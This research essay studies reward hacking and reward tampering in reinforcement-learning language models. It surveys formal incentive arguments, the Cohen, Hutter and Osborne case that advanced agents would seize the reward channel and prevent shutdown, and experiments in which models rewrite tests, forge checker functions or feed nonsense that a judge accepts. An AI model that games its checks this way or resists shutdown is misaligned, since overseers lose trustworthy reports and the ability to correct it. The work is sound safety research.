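When tampering with its reward has no downside, an agent has an incentive to do it even without lasting influence over the reward. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove this for an agent that can always take an action that sets its reward to the maximum of 1, while honest work earns at most $r < 1$ per step. (*Wireheading* is an older word for tampering with one's own reward, taken from experiments in which rats stimulated their own brains through electrodes.)

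Suppose the agent tampers now. It receives 1 and can go on receiving 1 for ever. If it works honestly now, it receives at most $r$, and the best it can do afterwards is to receive 1 for ever. The future is no better in the second case, so the value of tampering exceeds that of honest work by at least

$$1-r>0.$$

This holds for every discount factor $\gamma$ from 0 up to, but not including, 1. Even when $\gamma$ is 0 and only the next reward counts, tampering is the better choice.

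Africa and Ting tested the prediction on two small language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Each model completed a task and then graded its own answer. In one condition this grade was the reward, and in another the model still graded itself but an external score determined the reward. Comparing the two conditions separates the effect of controlling the reward from ordinary overconfidence.

The tasks were arithmetic, judging whether a film review was positive, and summarising news articles. On summaries, the reward Llama gave itself rose to about 0.95 while its external score stayed at about 0.05. The external score was about 0.20 when it was used as the reward. The gap between Llama's grade for its own work and the external score reached 0.92. That gap was already 0.55 when the grade had no effect on the reward, so control over the reward accounts for roughly 0.37 of it. Some of the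 0.55 may come from mismatched scales, because the external score measured overlap with a reference summary, and a good summary in different words scores low.

Models that controlled their own reward did not always abandon the task. Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 in arithmetic while inflating its grades. Its reward did not depend on that accuracy, so answering correctly did not lower it.

Africa and Ting list three conditions that favour tampering: the agent can influence the reward channel, that influence lasts across rounds, and the manipulated reward stays above the honest one for a sustained period. Their proof shows that a strong version of these conditions is sufficient for the incentive, but not that the conditions are necessary. When $\gamma$ is 0, a single opportunity to tamper is enough, and in the experiment each training update credited an answer only with its own reward. The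 models had 500 rounds to learn to tamper, but tampering raised their reward within a single round.

### Tampering that takes preparation

Duration matters when an agent must give up reward to gain control of the reward channel. Suppose, for illustration, that honest work earns a reward of 0.5 per step. To gain control, the agent must first spend $c$ steps on preparation that earns nothing. It then receives 1 per step for $k$ steps, until it loses control and returns to honest work.

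Over the $c+k$ steps, tampering earns $k$ and honest work earns $0.5(c+k)$. Tampering therefore pays only if

$$k>\tfrac12(c+k),\quad\text{or equivalently}\quad k>c.$$

If preparation takes $c=10$ steps and control lasts $k=8$ steps, tampering earns 8 points over the 18 steps, while honest work earns 9. If control lasts $k=30$ steps, tampering earns 30 points over the 40 steps, while honest work earns 20. An agent that counts only the next $H$ steps can expect at most $H-c$ points from tampering, compared with $H/2$ from honest work. Tampering therefore cannot earn more than honest work when $H$ is $2c$ or less (here, 20 steps), however long control would last.

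The threshold also depends on how much the agent can earn honestly. If honest work earns $h$ a step, control must last longer than $c\,h/(1-h)$ steps. With ten steps of preparation, that means more than 90 steps for an agent that earns 0.9 honestly, but little more than one for an agent that earns 0.1. This may be one reason coding agents attempt shortcuts mostly on hard problems, as Gui found, though harder problems also keep an agent searching for longer.

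Once the agent has spent the ten steps on preparation, it cannot recover them, so at every later step it chooses between a reward of 1 from the channel it controls and 0.5 from honest work. Going back to honest work would lower its reward for as long as control lasts. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) similarly argues that an agent that has found an easy way to get high reward will not be inclined to stop, which could cause further problems for agents that operate over long periods.

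Discounting can make even permanent control of the reward channel worth less than honest work. For example, an agent might earn 0.5 per step from honest work, or nothing during ten steps of preparation and then 1 per step from permanent control. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for only 0.35 of a reward now, so control is worth about 3.5 and honest work 5. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, control is worth about 90 and honest work 50.

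A longer horizon can also make tampering less attractive. Suppose the developers notice when control lapses and shut the agent down, so that it earns nothing afterwards. With 30 steps of control and a horizon of 40 steps, tampering earns 30 and honest work earns 20. With a horizon of 100 steps, tampering still earns 30, but honest work earns 50. The longer the horizon, the longer control must last for tampering to earn more than honest work. At 100 steps, it must last more than 50.

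The leap-year task is different because it gives a single reward at the end, with no discounting. Preparation therefore forgoes no reward, and its only drawback is the risk of running out of time for the task. For tasks of this kind, the timing of control matters rather than its duration, because control over the test file has to hold only while the script computes the verdict. An edit that survives for hours earns nothing if the grader restores the file just before the final run.

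### Securing the reward signal for good

If shutdown makes temporary control of the reward not worth seeking, an agent that plans far ahead has a reason to prevent the shutdown. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that sufficiently advanced agents would do so under six assumptions. Cohen explained the argument with a thought experiment in the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

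In one thought experiment, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly measures how good the world is. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The agent has to learn which actions raise this reward. Two models of the world fit everything it has seen. In the *distal* model, reward equals the number on the box, and in the *proximal* model, it equals the number in the camera's image.

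Past data fit both models, because the camera has always recorded the number on the box. The agent can test the models by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper, which refutes the distal model. No experiment can refute the proximal model in the same way, because every reward reaches the agent through the camera and, as Cohen and colleagues put it, the agent can never tell the message from its referent.

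The coding agent could face the same ambiguity. Its past rewards may fit equally well with the hypothesis that correct code earns a pass and the hypothesis that a pass comes from whatever makes the script return one. Changing an expected value would show which is right.

The six assumptions, in plain terms, are as follows.

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about an unfamiliar environment, including the origin of its reward, at least as well as a human does.
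2. It is likely to plan rationally under uncertainty, which includes weighing the cost of finding something out against the value of knowing it.
3. It is unlikely to have a large built-in bias towards the distal model and against the proximal one.
4. An experiment that separates the two models costs little, whichever model is true.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably bring it about.
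6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker opponent in any game that it is possible to win.

An agent that takes both models seriously and can test them with little loss will run the test and adopt the proximal model. From then on, it does best by keeping a high number in front of the camera and preventing any interference. Cohen says a brief hack would be a poor plan because people would notice and switch the agent off. The agent would have to gain enough power to stop them, and the last two assumptions imply that it probably could.

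The agent would also have no natural stopping point. If it were 99.9999% certain of keeping its reward for the next million years, it could still gain by raising that to 99.99999%, perhaps by building defences against a comet. Its objective does not penalize the energy this uses. People would want some of that energy for other purposes, such as growing food, and Cohen expects them to lose the competition for it.

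Whether testing the proximal model is worthwhile depends on the agent's bias against it, the reward lost during the test and the horizon. Suppose, for illustration, that the test means giving up two steps of honest work, worth 1 point in total, and would raise the reward from 0.5 to 1 a step if the model is correct. An agent that gives the model a 10% chance expects to gain 0.05 a step from the test, so it makes up the lost point after 20 steps. If it gives the model a one-in-a-million chance, it needs 2 million steps. A strong enough bias or a short enough horizon therefore makes the test irrational, and the argument no longer applies.

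Cohen accepts that some agents would escape for such reasons. A program that has only ever played chess would probably never consider that its world might contain a planet, a computer and a memory cell that records the winner, because a world made of chess games is far simpler. He has also designed a pessimistic agent that violates the assumption about rational exploration. An agent that counts only the next few rewards would give up a relatively large share of them by running the experiment.

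An interviewer on Hear This Idea suggested removing the ambiguity by holding the paper in front of the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that those rewards do not count. Cohen replied that if a button sent this signal, the proximal model would need only a small amendment. Under the amended model, reward equals what the camera sees unless someone has pressed the button. Many such amendments might make the proximal model too complicated for the agent to consider, and he would like researchers to study whether that could work.

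Coding agents already tamper with tests on a much smaller scale, and they don't need to plan for lasting power to do it. Their episode ends once the test results are in, so their return doesn't fall if a developer discovers the edit the next day. Cohen's argument concerns agents that must keep acting and receiving reward after people have had time to respond.

### Does training on reward produce an agent that pursues it?

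In this argument, an agent uses reward as information about what to achieve. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner objects that reward shapes a policy without generally becoming its goal. REINFORCE updates can train a policy to write correct functions without the policy representing reward at all. If the policy has come to aim at working code, rewriting a test does not further that aim, even if the policy could predict that doing so would raise the reward.

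One of the podcast's hosts compared this view of training to breeding dogs. Someone takes ten dogs from a litter, breeds from the one that performs a task best, and repeats this for generations. The dogs improve without knowing about the selection or wanting to satisfy it. Similarly, natural selection favours people who leave many descendants, but most people do not treat that as their aim.

Cohen's main reply is another thought experiment, in which an agent plays an unfamiliar video game 50 times and then moves on to a new one. To do well, it has to use its first attempts to learn what raises the score and its remaining attempts to raise it. It must therefore treat some observation as evidence about its goal. A physical process delivers that observation, and a sufficiently capable agent could interfere with that process. Cohen adds that an agent that isn't trying to collect reward is unlikely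 to collect far more of it than any person could.

He regards evolution as a weak counterexample because it is a slow optimiser that learns only from real lives. Sperm banks have not existed long enough for selection to adapt people to them. A reinforcement learning algorithm with a model of the world could train a policy on imagined situations of that kind before they arise, correcting a goal that has only coincided with reward in the past.

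The video-game reply is strongest for agents that learn what to do during the task. A coding agent does not see its final evaluation until the episode is over, but it may run the available tests and read the results as it works. If it uses a failed test as evidence about the code, as a programmer does, it would gain nothing from forging the result, but it would gain a great deal if its goal were the passing result itself. Both kinds of agent would study the tests carefully and predict their results well, so skill at forming hypotheses does not distinguish them.

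The dispute therefore depends on the third assumption, that advanced agents have no large bias towards the distal model. Cohen acknowledges this when he discusses chess. Where others say that a program simply wants to win, he says that it is convinced that reward comes from winning, and he considers the two descriptions equivalent. He thinks Turner's policies are possible, but only if training gives them an enormous bias towards the distal model, which he doubts will happen for agents that act in the wider world. Researchers can test particular models for a tendency to seek reward, and the results are better evidence about those models than either argument.

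The two descriptions imply different behaviour once the agent sees a rewritten test earn a pass. A reward maximiser that had been almost certain of the distal model would change its mind and start rewriting tests deliberately. A policy that aims at working code would have no reason to repeat the rewrite.

During training, though, an update can reinforce a rewarded edit whatever the policy's reason for making it. Turner's objection is a reason to doubt that agents will seek control of their reward, but it doesn't apply to tampering that occurs by chance in a rollout and earns a reward.

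## How repeated training trials find and reinforce an exploit

Repeated training can turn an accidental exploit into a regular behavior. When the policy samples an exploit and the proxy gives it a high reward, the update makes the exploit slightly more likely. The next round then contains more rewarded exploits, and its update makes them more likely still. If the proxy usually gives the exploit a low reward, the updates make it rarer.

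A policy can find an exploit at first without looking for one. The research group EleutherAI fine-tuned the model GPT-OSS-20B on examples of cheating, then read the model's reasoning before it cheated on other coding problems. According to EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators*, 35 of 56 successful exploits at an early stage followed reasoning that contained no word such as "exploit", "cheat" or "bypass". At a later stage only 32 of 192 did. The exploits looked accidental at first and deliberate later. EleutherAI trained the model on examples instead of rewards, so the experiment is only a rough guide to what happens in reinforcement learning.

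### From rare to common

An exploit can stay rare for many rounds and then spread within a few. *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), from Prime Intellect, a company that sells tools for training models, describes an experiment with a deliberately pointless exploit. Researchers asked a small Llama model for stories about an ancient forest and rewarded it for using a particular word that the prompt did not mention. They repeated the experiment with other words.

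| Rewarded word | Stories with the word before training | Training steps until half had it |
|---|---|---|
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |

Even "Tuesday", which has no natural place in a story about a forest, had reached 47.7% when the run stopped at step 100. Prime Intellect concludes that rarity delays an exploit without preventing it. That holds for the words it tried, the rarest of which appeared in about one in 600 stories. A word that appeared once in a billion stories would almost certainly never occur in a run this size, so no update could reinforce it.

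The exploit's growth speeds up because each update depends on differences in reward between attempts. If a share $p$ of attempts earns a bonus of 1, the variance of the bonus is $p(1-p)$. The variance is close to zero when the exploit is rare, highest when half the attempts contain it, and zero when all of them do. In Prime Intellect's runs with the word "silver", the share of answers containing the word rose from near zero to about half in roughly 20 steps, and the variance peaked within two steps of the takeoff. Once every attempt contains the exploit, they all earn the same bonus and there are no honest attempts left to reinforce.

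### How GRPO weighs a rare success

Most of the experiments below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a training method that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced. As Lambert explains, GRPO does without the second network that some earlier methods train to estimate how well the policy should do, and compares each answer with a group of answers to the same prompt. The weight that it gives answer $i$ in the update, called the answer's *advantage*, is

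$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma},$$

where $r_i$ is the answer's reward, $\bar r$ is the average reward in its group, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose a coding agent makes eight attempts at a bug, each worth 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and a share $q$ of them pass. Every passing attempt then has the advantage

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

These advantages are for groups of eight attempts, with the variance estimated in the usual way by dividing by seven. If a hard-coded function is the only pass, its advantage is 2.47. If it is one of seven passes, its advantage is 0.35. If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the policy. Training therefore reinforces an exploit most strongly on tasks that the policy can rarely do honestly.

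Most of this difference comes from subtracting the mean. Without the division, the two advantages would be 0.875 and 0.125, still a ratio of seven to one. The division separately magnifies the updates from groups where nearly all attempts have the same result. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that GRPO weights a small improvement in a prompt's pass rate $p$ by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 2 at a pass rate of 50% and about 10 at 1% or 99%. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division and weights all improvements equally.

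### Predicting which exploit comes first

How often an exploit earns a reward depends on how often the policy produces it, called its *propensity*, and how often the proxy accepts it, called its *false-positive rate*. The product of the two is the exploit's *exposure*. Multiplied by the number of rollouts in a training step, it gives the expected number of rewarded exploits per step. With 256 rollouts, a propensity of 4% and a false-positive rate of 60%, that number is

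$$256\times0.04\times0.60\approx6.1.$$

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested whether exposure predicts which exploit a policy learns first. They trained a small Qwen model on mathematics problems. Another language model judged each answer against a reference answer, and its verdict was the only reward. Judges of this kind sometimes accept nonsense, such as a lone opening brace, the words "Thought process:" alone, or a bare assurance that the answer is correct. Lyu and colleagues collected 14 such patterns and tested each on seven judges across 471 problems. One judge accepted the brace on 63% of problems, while another accepted each pattern on at most 0.4%.

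They then needed a policy that produced the patterns. Left alone, the Qwen model had done so in only 19 of 174,760 responses. Even if a judge accepted every one of them, a step of 256 rollouts would contain

$$256\times\frac{19}{174{,}760}\approx0.028$$

rewarded exploits, which comes to about eight in a run of 300 steps. Lyu and colleagues therefore seeded the patterns. They fine-tuned the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers after replacing some of the answers with the patterns, each of which took up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. They made three versions and rotated the doses, so that every pattern had every dose once. The rotation changed a pattern's propensity while leaving its false-positive rate alone.

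The main experiment had 36 runs. Twenty-four covered every combination of four judges, three seeded versions, and two problem sets, one hard and one easy. Nine more used three other judges on the hard problems, and the remaining three used a policy without seeding. Lyu and colleagues tested the policy on 200 outputs every ten steps. They counted exploitation as starting when the share of wrong but accepted outputs showing a given pattern had risen by at least five percentage points and the increase held at the next test.

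In all 12 runs where exploitation began, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure, which is the product of false-positive rate and propensity. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only six of these runs and the highest propensity in only two. In five runs, it ranked highest on neither factor. The unseeded runs showed no exploitation.

A judge's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of whether policies would exploit it. R1-Distill-Verifier, a fine-tuned version of another judge, marked ordinary answers more accurately than the original (97.9% against 93.3%) but also accepted more nonsense. On the hard problems, policies exploited it in all three seeded versions but exploited the original in only one.

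Before onset, each exploited pattern had collected between 234 and 804 rewards. The more rewards it collected per step, the sooner onset came. Lyu and colleagues fitted a curve to the 12 runs,

$$t\approx\frac{281}{x^{1.03}},$$

where $t$ is the onset step and $x$ is the expected number of rewarded exploits per step at the start. The example above, with 6.1 a step, would reach onset at about step 43. At the unseeded rate of 0.028 the same curve gives a figure of more than 11,000 steps. That is far outside the range of the data, but it suggests why a run of 300 steps showed nothing.

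In the main runs, the 14 patterns together took up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, which is far more cheating than most real data would contain. To address this, Lyu and colleagues did six runs with only two patterns each, seeded at 3% to 3.8% in total. They chose each pair so that either frequency or acceptance rate, used alone, would predict the wrong winner. In one pair, the policy claimed to have used "advanced algorithms" in 2.1% of responses, and the judge accepted the claim 61% of the time. The other pattern, an empty explanation of why the answer was right, appeared in 0.6% of responses and passed 90% of the time. The more frequent pattern had the higher exposure and won. In a different pair, the slightly rarer pattern won because the judge accepted it three times as often. The pattern with the higher exposure won in all six runs. Onset came somewhat earlier than the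 curve predicted, but within the margin recorded beforehand.

### What happens when one exploit stops working

Developers who notice an exploit usually block it. Lyu and colleagues simulated this in four more runs by automatically rejecting one pattern, but all four policies still learned to exploit the judge.

In two runs, the researchers blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, but a different pattern, which had dominated before, dominated again. An audit that ranks flaws by how readily a judge accepts them would have directed developers to the wrong pattern. In the other two runs, they blocked the previously dominant pattern. Another replaced it only 10 or 20 steps later than the original onset, so fixing the right pattern would have given developers little extra time.

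Exposure predicted three of the four winners. In the fourth run, the pattern with the highest remaining exposure stayed flat, because the judge accepted it 30% of the time and the policy's average answer 26% of the time. A pattern that does hardly better than its group's average gets hardly any push. For an exploit that the judge accepts at rate $f$, in groups with an average acceptance rate $q$, the expected advantage is proportional to

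$$\frac{f-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}.$$

This also explains why one exploit can replace another later in the run. At the start, when about 21% of answers pass, patterns with acceptance rates of 69% and 86% both gain. Once the 69% pattern fills most groups, the average pass rate approaches 69% and only the 86% pattern can still gain. In four runs, the exploit that trailed early had the higher false-positive rate. In three of those, it had overtaken the early leader by step 300, even though its starting exposure was much lower. Exposure measured before training predicts which exploit will appear first, but not which will dominate later.

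### Why exploitation began only on hard problems

In the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, a problem counted as hard if the original model solved it once or twice in eight attempts, and easy if it solved it five to seven times. All 12 runs with exploitation used hard problems. In seven of the 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the problem set, the policy learned to exploit the judge on the hard problems but not on the easy ones. No pair showed the reverse. On easy problems, the policy did not learn even patterns that should have earned up to nine rewards a step.

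The judges were equally strict on easy and hard problems early in training, accepting 14.7% of the nonsense answers in each set. But they accepted only 19% to 23% of all answers to the hard problems, against 61% to 67% for the easy ones, so an accepted exploit had about 2.6 times the advantage on a hard problem. For an exploit that a judge accepts 60% of the time, the expression above equals 1 on a hard problem where 20% of answers pass, so the exploit spreads. On an easy problem where 65% pass, the expression is slightly negative and the exploit dies out.

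Lyu and colleagues calculate that a large gap would remain even if GRPO did not divide by the standard deviation, with advantages of about 0.8 on hard problems and 0.35 on easy ones. They also caution that the two sets came partly from different sources, so they may have differed in more than difficulty. However, the finding agrees with their account of results from CATCH, a coding testbed where both a model's initial propensity to hack and the difficulty of earning reward affected when hacking emerged.

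Easy tasks are not always safe from reward hacking. Prime Intellect gave its Llama model a writing task with checkable rules and added a bonus for the word "silver". Half the answers contained the word after 38 steps when the rules were nearly impossible to satisfy together, and after 77 when the model could gradually improve at them. When the task was so easy that every answer already got full marks, this took 47 to 51 steps.

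The difference probably comes from how each setup rewarded the exploit. Lyu and colleagues' judges gave a single pass or fail, so an exploit could score no higher than a correct answer, and on easy problems most answers were correct. Prime Intellect added its bonus to the task score. If all answers get full marks on the task, only the bonus distinguishes them, and the whole update reinforces using the word. A code reviewer that awards style points to programs that already pass their tests could have the same effect.

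### What sets the time of a takeover

Lyu and colleagues kept the size of the training step, the learning rate and the length of the run fixed. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva varied these conditions in *SimHack* (2026), using 325 runs with more than 19 million rollouts. They trained two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, on programming problems from the website LeetCode.

In most of these runs, the prompt described run_tests() as the function that would evaluate the solution but did not include its code. The model could write its own function with that name, and the environment would run it. A program got full reward if it passed either the real tests or the model's version, so the model could get full reward by writing a function that checked nothing. Deng and colleagues defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half the rollouts contained a hack.

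They found that onset depended on much more than the initial hacking rate. Some policies took longer to reach onset than others that had hacked less often before training. The same starting policy could also reach onset at very different times depending on the learning rate, the order of the problems or the number of rollouts per problem.

Raising the number of rollouts per problem from 16 to 64 could make hacking start earlier, as expected if a larger sample is more likely to contain a rare exploit. But the number of problems per step stayed at 16, so the total also rose, from 256 to 1,024 rollouts per step. At the same exploit rate, four times as many rollouts produce four times as many rewarded exploits per step. The comparison therefore shows that hacking can take over in fewer steps, but not that it takes over after fewer rollouts.

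The order of the problems also mattered. Training often starts with easy problems and moves on to hard ones. Deng and colleagues found that this order led to earlier onset than many alternatives. They suggest this is because it leaves until the end the hard problems, for which correct programs are rare and compete little with the exploit.

To find better orders without a full run for each, Deng and colleagues built a simulator. For every problem, it tracks the probability that the policy will answer correctly, hack or do something else. It draws a batch of outcomes, adjusts the probabilities and repeats. The adjustments include how a rewarded hack on one problem affects the others, which is estimated from a few real runs. After fitting the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model, they predicted the larger model's median onset under eight other training set-ups, with an average error of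 11.3%. When they used five real runs of a set-up to predict five others, the average error was 23.5%, so chance alone changes onset a good deal.

Deng and colleagues then used the simulator to pick four promising problem orders and trained models on them. On average, hacking became dominant 96.6% later than with four standard orders of the same problems. The models also wrote correct programs slightly more often before then, a relative increase of 4.7%. Reordering the problems left the loophole in place and only delayed the hacking.

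The weak link between initial hacking and onset and the strong link that Lyu and colleagues found can both hold, because the two studies made different comparisons. Lyu and colleagues studied which of several exploits would become dominant within one run, where all the exploits shared a policy, a learning rate and a set of problems. Deng and colleagues compared runs in which these factors differed. A policy with high exposure can still reach onset late if each reward changes it only a little.

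The number of rewards needed to establish an exploit varies. In Prime Intellect's experiment, the word "copper" initially earned a reward in about 0.4 stories per batch of 128. The curve that Lyu and colleagues fitted would put onset after step 700, but half the stories contained the word by step 45. Prime Intellect's learning rate was 100 times higher, and all the stories answered a single prompt, so each reward probably had a much larger effect. Within that experiment, where only the word changed, a higher starting rate was still associated with an earlier takeover.

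The two teams also counted different things. Exposure includes only exploits that earn a reward. Deng and colleagues' hacking rate includes failed attempts to cheat, and programs that tampered with the evaluation but would have passed the real tests anyway. A policy that often tries to cheat and fails would have a high hacking rate but low exposure.

### Models that did not learn to hack

Some training runs contain an open loophole and still produce little hacking. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes many attempts to get Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters to discover exploits through reinforcement learning. EleutherAI built about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit, ranging from inserting a certain string in a comment to altering the inputs from which the checker computed its expected answers. Each exploit had its own faulty checker and a hint from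 which a model could in principle work out the flaw. The researchers varied the mix of exploits, the training settings and the number of turns, but the models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. Some of the apparent hacking was honest code with bugs that a weak checker missed.

EleutherAI suspects that Qwen3 models don't readily carry hacking over from one coding problem to another, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Deng and colleagues saw smaller Qwen3 models take up hacking on hundreds of problems. In their environment the same trick worked on every problem, so each reward strengthened the same behaviour. EleutherAI's problems divided the rewards among 26 tricks, with about 29 problems for each. Unless success with one trick makes the others more likely, training has to reinforce each trick separately, starting from very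 few examples. If this explanation is right, learning to hack depends on repeating the same exploit, and not just on the total number of trials. Nobody has tested this by varying only the number of tricks.

A simpler environment shows how much the starting policy matters. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used an arithmetic game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 3, 5 and 7 can make 22 as 3 × 5 + 7. The model received the puzzle in one file and the test in another, and could rewrite both. It could therefore solve the puzzle, change the target to a number it could reach, or make the test pass any answer.

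Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models with GRPO. The reward was based on the test result, plus a small amount for correct formatting. Two models learned to hack, and the other six got better at the puzzle. All eight could edit the test from the first step, so access and repetition were not enough to produce hacking, at least within the length of these runs.

The researchers then prepared the six honest models in a common way, by fine-tuning them on solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini. They collected about 16,000 solutions and kept those that passed the same faulty test, which removed failures but kept hacks. About 1.2% of the remaining 15,599 solutions, fewer than 200, were hacks. o4-mini had produced them without any instruction to cheat.

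After that preparation, reinforcement learning instead raised hacking rates in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B from near zero to peaks of 80% to 90%. Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero, and two smaller models stayed below 20%. The hacking in Qwen2.5-7B depended on the few bad examples used in fine-tuning. When Khalifa and colleagues removed them before fine-tuning and repeated the same training, hacking stayed near zero throughout and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles.

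A further experiment varied the share of hacks in a fixed set of 2,000 examples. Runs with 10% or 20% hacks began hacking earlier than runs with 5%. In Llama 3.2 3B, the share affected only how quickly hacking developed, and hacking eventually reached about 80% with all three shares. In Qwen2.5-3B, the share also affected the final level of hacking, which was about 19% with the 5% share and between 45% and 52% with the larger shares.

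The bad examples also determined which exploit won. Qwen2.5-7B, which had seen o4-mini's hacks, almost always overwrote the test. Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to hack from reinforcement alone, always changed the target instead. Both exploits earned full reward every time, so their false-positive rates were equal, and exposure would favour whichever the model produced more often at the start. (The habit also carried over to programming problems outside the game.)

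Two models hacked without seeding, and Llama 3.1 8B did not hack with it, so seeding is neither necessary nor sufficient for hacking. But it raises the risk considerably, and it can enter a training set unintentionally.

### Rediscovering loopholes in laws and contracts

The exploits described so far were either simple tricks or flaws that researchers had planted. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested whether the same training loop would find loopholes that people had found in real rules. They took 32 cases, including securities regulation, drug patents and airline tickets, in which an institution had amended its rules to close known loopholes. They gave a Qwen3 model the unamended rules, a role and a scoring scheme. The model wrote a plan, and a second language model translated it into actions and scored the result. The researchers did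 not tell the Qwen3 model to look for loopholes.

In the airline case, the model played a traveller who earned points for arriving cheaply. One of its plans recommended hidden-city ticketing, buying a cheaper ticket to a more distant city and leaving at the stopover. The plan advised carrying only hand luggage, since checked bags would continue to the final destination, and keeping frequent-flyer accounts separate from such bookings. It matched nine of the ten amendments that closed loopholes in these rules.

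Across the 32 cases, training found 61.25% of the loopholes that institutions had later closed. The researchers used another language model to judge whether a plan matched a loophole, and its judgments agreed with those of human annotators on 93 of 100 sampled pairs. After each round, they added a rule against every loophole that had worked, so the model could not keep earning points from the same one. They trained with Dr. GRPO, so the loop of finding and reinforcing exploits does not depend on dividing by the group's standard deviation.

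Most of this success came from repeated attempts, and updating the model added only a little. When Liu and colleagues gave the original, frozen model the same number of attempts, it found 53.75% of the loopholes. The updates added 7.5 percentage points and raised the share of plans that matched a real loophole from 84% to 91%. On 20 fictional cases with planted loopholes, however, the frozen model found more than the trained one (60.6% compared with 52.1%).

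Variety among the attempts also mattered. When Liu and colleagues made the model's sampling less random during training in three of the historical cases, the share of loopholes it found fell from 70% to 57%. Other restraints, such as a penalty for moving away from the original model, had little effect. The loopholes in the historical cases were already public, so the model may have read about some of them before this training.

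## How earlier training lets a model exploit a new proxy at the first attempt

The frozen model in Liu and colleagues' experiment found more than half of the loopholes without training on them, but it had many attempts. Other models exploit a proxy on their first attempt. These first-attempt cases refute the claim that an agent must interact repeatedly with a proxy before exploiting it, unless practice on earlier tasks counts as interaction.

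### Gridworlds without training

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, adapted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid-based games from 2017, for language models. Five of the games have both an *observed reward*, which is the proxy, and a *hidden reward*, which measures what the designers want. The prompt shows the model the grid as text, its last four steps and the actions it can take, but not the goal, the scoring or the safety rules. They tested four models for 100 episodes each without training them on the games. The models learned nothing from one episode to the next, so each episode was in effect a first attempt.

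In one game, the shortest path to the goal crosses a forbidden square. Crossing it always lowers the hidden reward, but it lowers the observed reward only if a supervisor is present. All four models preferred the short path. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 on observed reward and 13.39 on hidden reward. In another game, the agent is supposed to water tomato plants, but it can use a bucket that makes every plant look watered. GPT-5-mini scored 13.26 on observed reward and 3.41 on hidden reward. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.01 on both, so it gained nothing from the bucket.

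The models earned reward they did not deserve, so this counts as reward hacking, but it is weaker evidence that they were pursuing the proxy. They took the short path even when the supervisor was there and crossing the forbidden square lowered their observed reward. An agent exploiting the supervisor's absence would have taken the long path in those episodes. The models may not have known that the square was forbidden.

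Good scores can mislead in the same way. One game has a square that may shut the agent down, and a safe agent does not try to avoid it. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.27 on hidden reward because it mistook the square for an object to collect and walked into it.

In the boat-race game, which resembles CoastRunners, GPT-5-mini moved back and forth between two squares instead of completing laps, even after noting in its reasoning that it had been doing so. Çağatan and Zhao tested whether an unclear task caused such failures by telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, and its hidden reward rose from −9.06 to 21.96. They conclude that ambiguity is not the main cause, because Qwen3-235B-Thinking reached 48.42 without any instructions. But this compares two different models, and a better reasoner may just be better at guessing an unstated goal.

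Smaller models did need training before they hacked. Four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, started near the bottom of the scale on both observed and hidden reward. After training with GRPO on observed reward, the largest scored about 40 observed and 25 hidden in the supervisor game. In the boat race, the two largest ended at about 22 observed and close to 0 hidden. Repeated interaction produced these gaps, but the untrained models could barely cross a grid, so their low scores may reflect a lack of general skill rather than a need to practise the exploit.

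The larger models already had that skill. Their developers don't publish full training recipes, but Çağatan and Zhao note that these typically include reinforcement learning on code and mathematics. We therefore can't tell from the experiment which part of their earlier training mattered.

### Knowledge from text and habits from other tasks

Knowledge from pretraining can help a model hack a new proxy at the first attempt. Pretraining text includes bug reports, programming forums and research papers, some of which describe ways to cheat a test. A model that has read that some test scripts treat an early exit as a pass can try exiting early on a test suite it has never seen.

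Earlier training can also make an exploit habitual. If a coding agent has earned reward on hundreds of bugs by hard-coding the values in the visible tests, it is likely to do the same on the next bug. A model may know of an exploit and hardly ever use it, whereas a habit makes the exploit a likely response. Both knowledge and habit can raise an exploit's propensity, and therefore its exposure, before training on the new proxy begins.

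In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) deliberately taught a pretrained model about reward hacks through synthetic documents or its prompt. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding environments that Anthropic uses to train its own models, and it learned to hack them. The model also misbehaved in situations outside that training, for example by cooperating with malicious users and trying to sabotage code.

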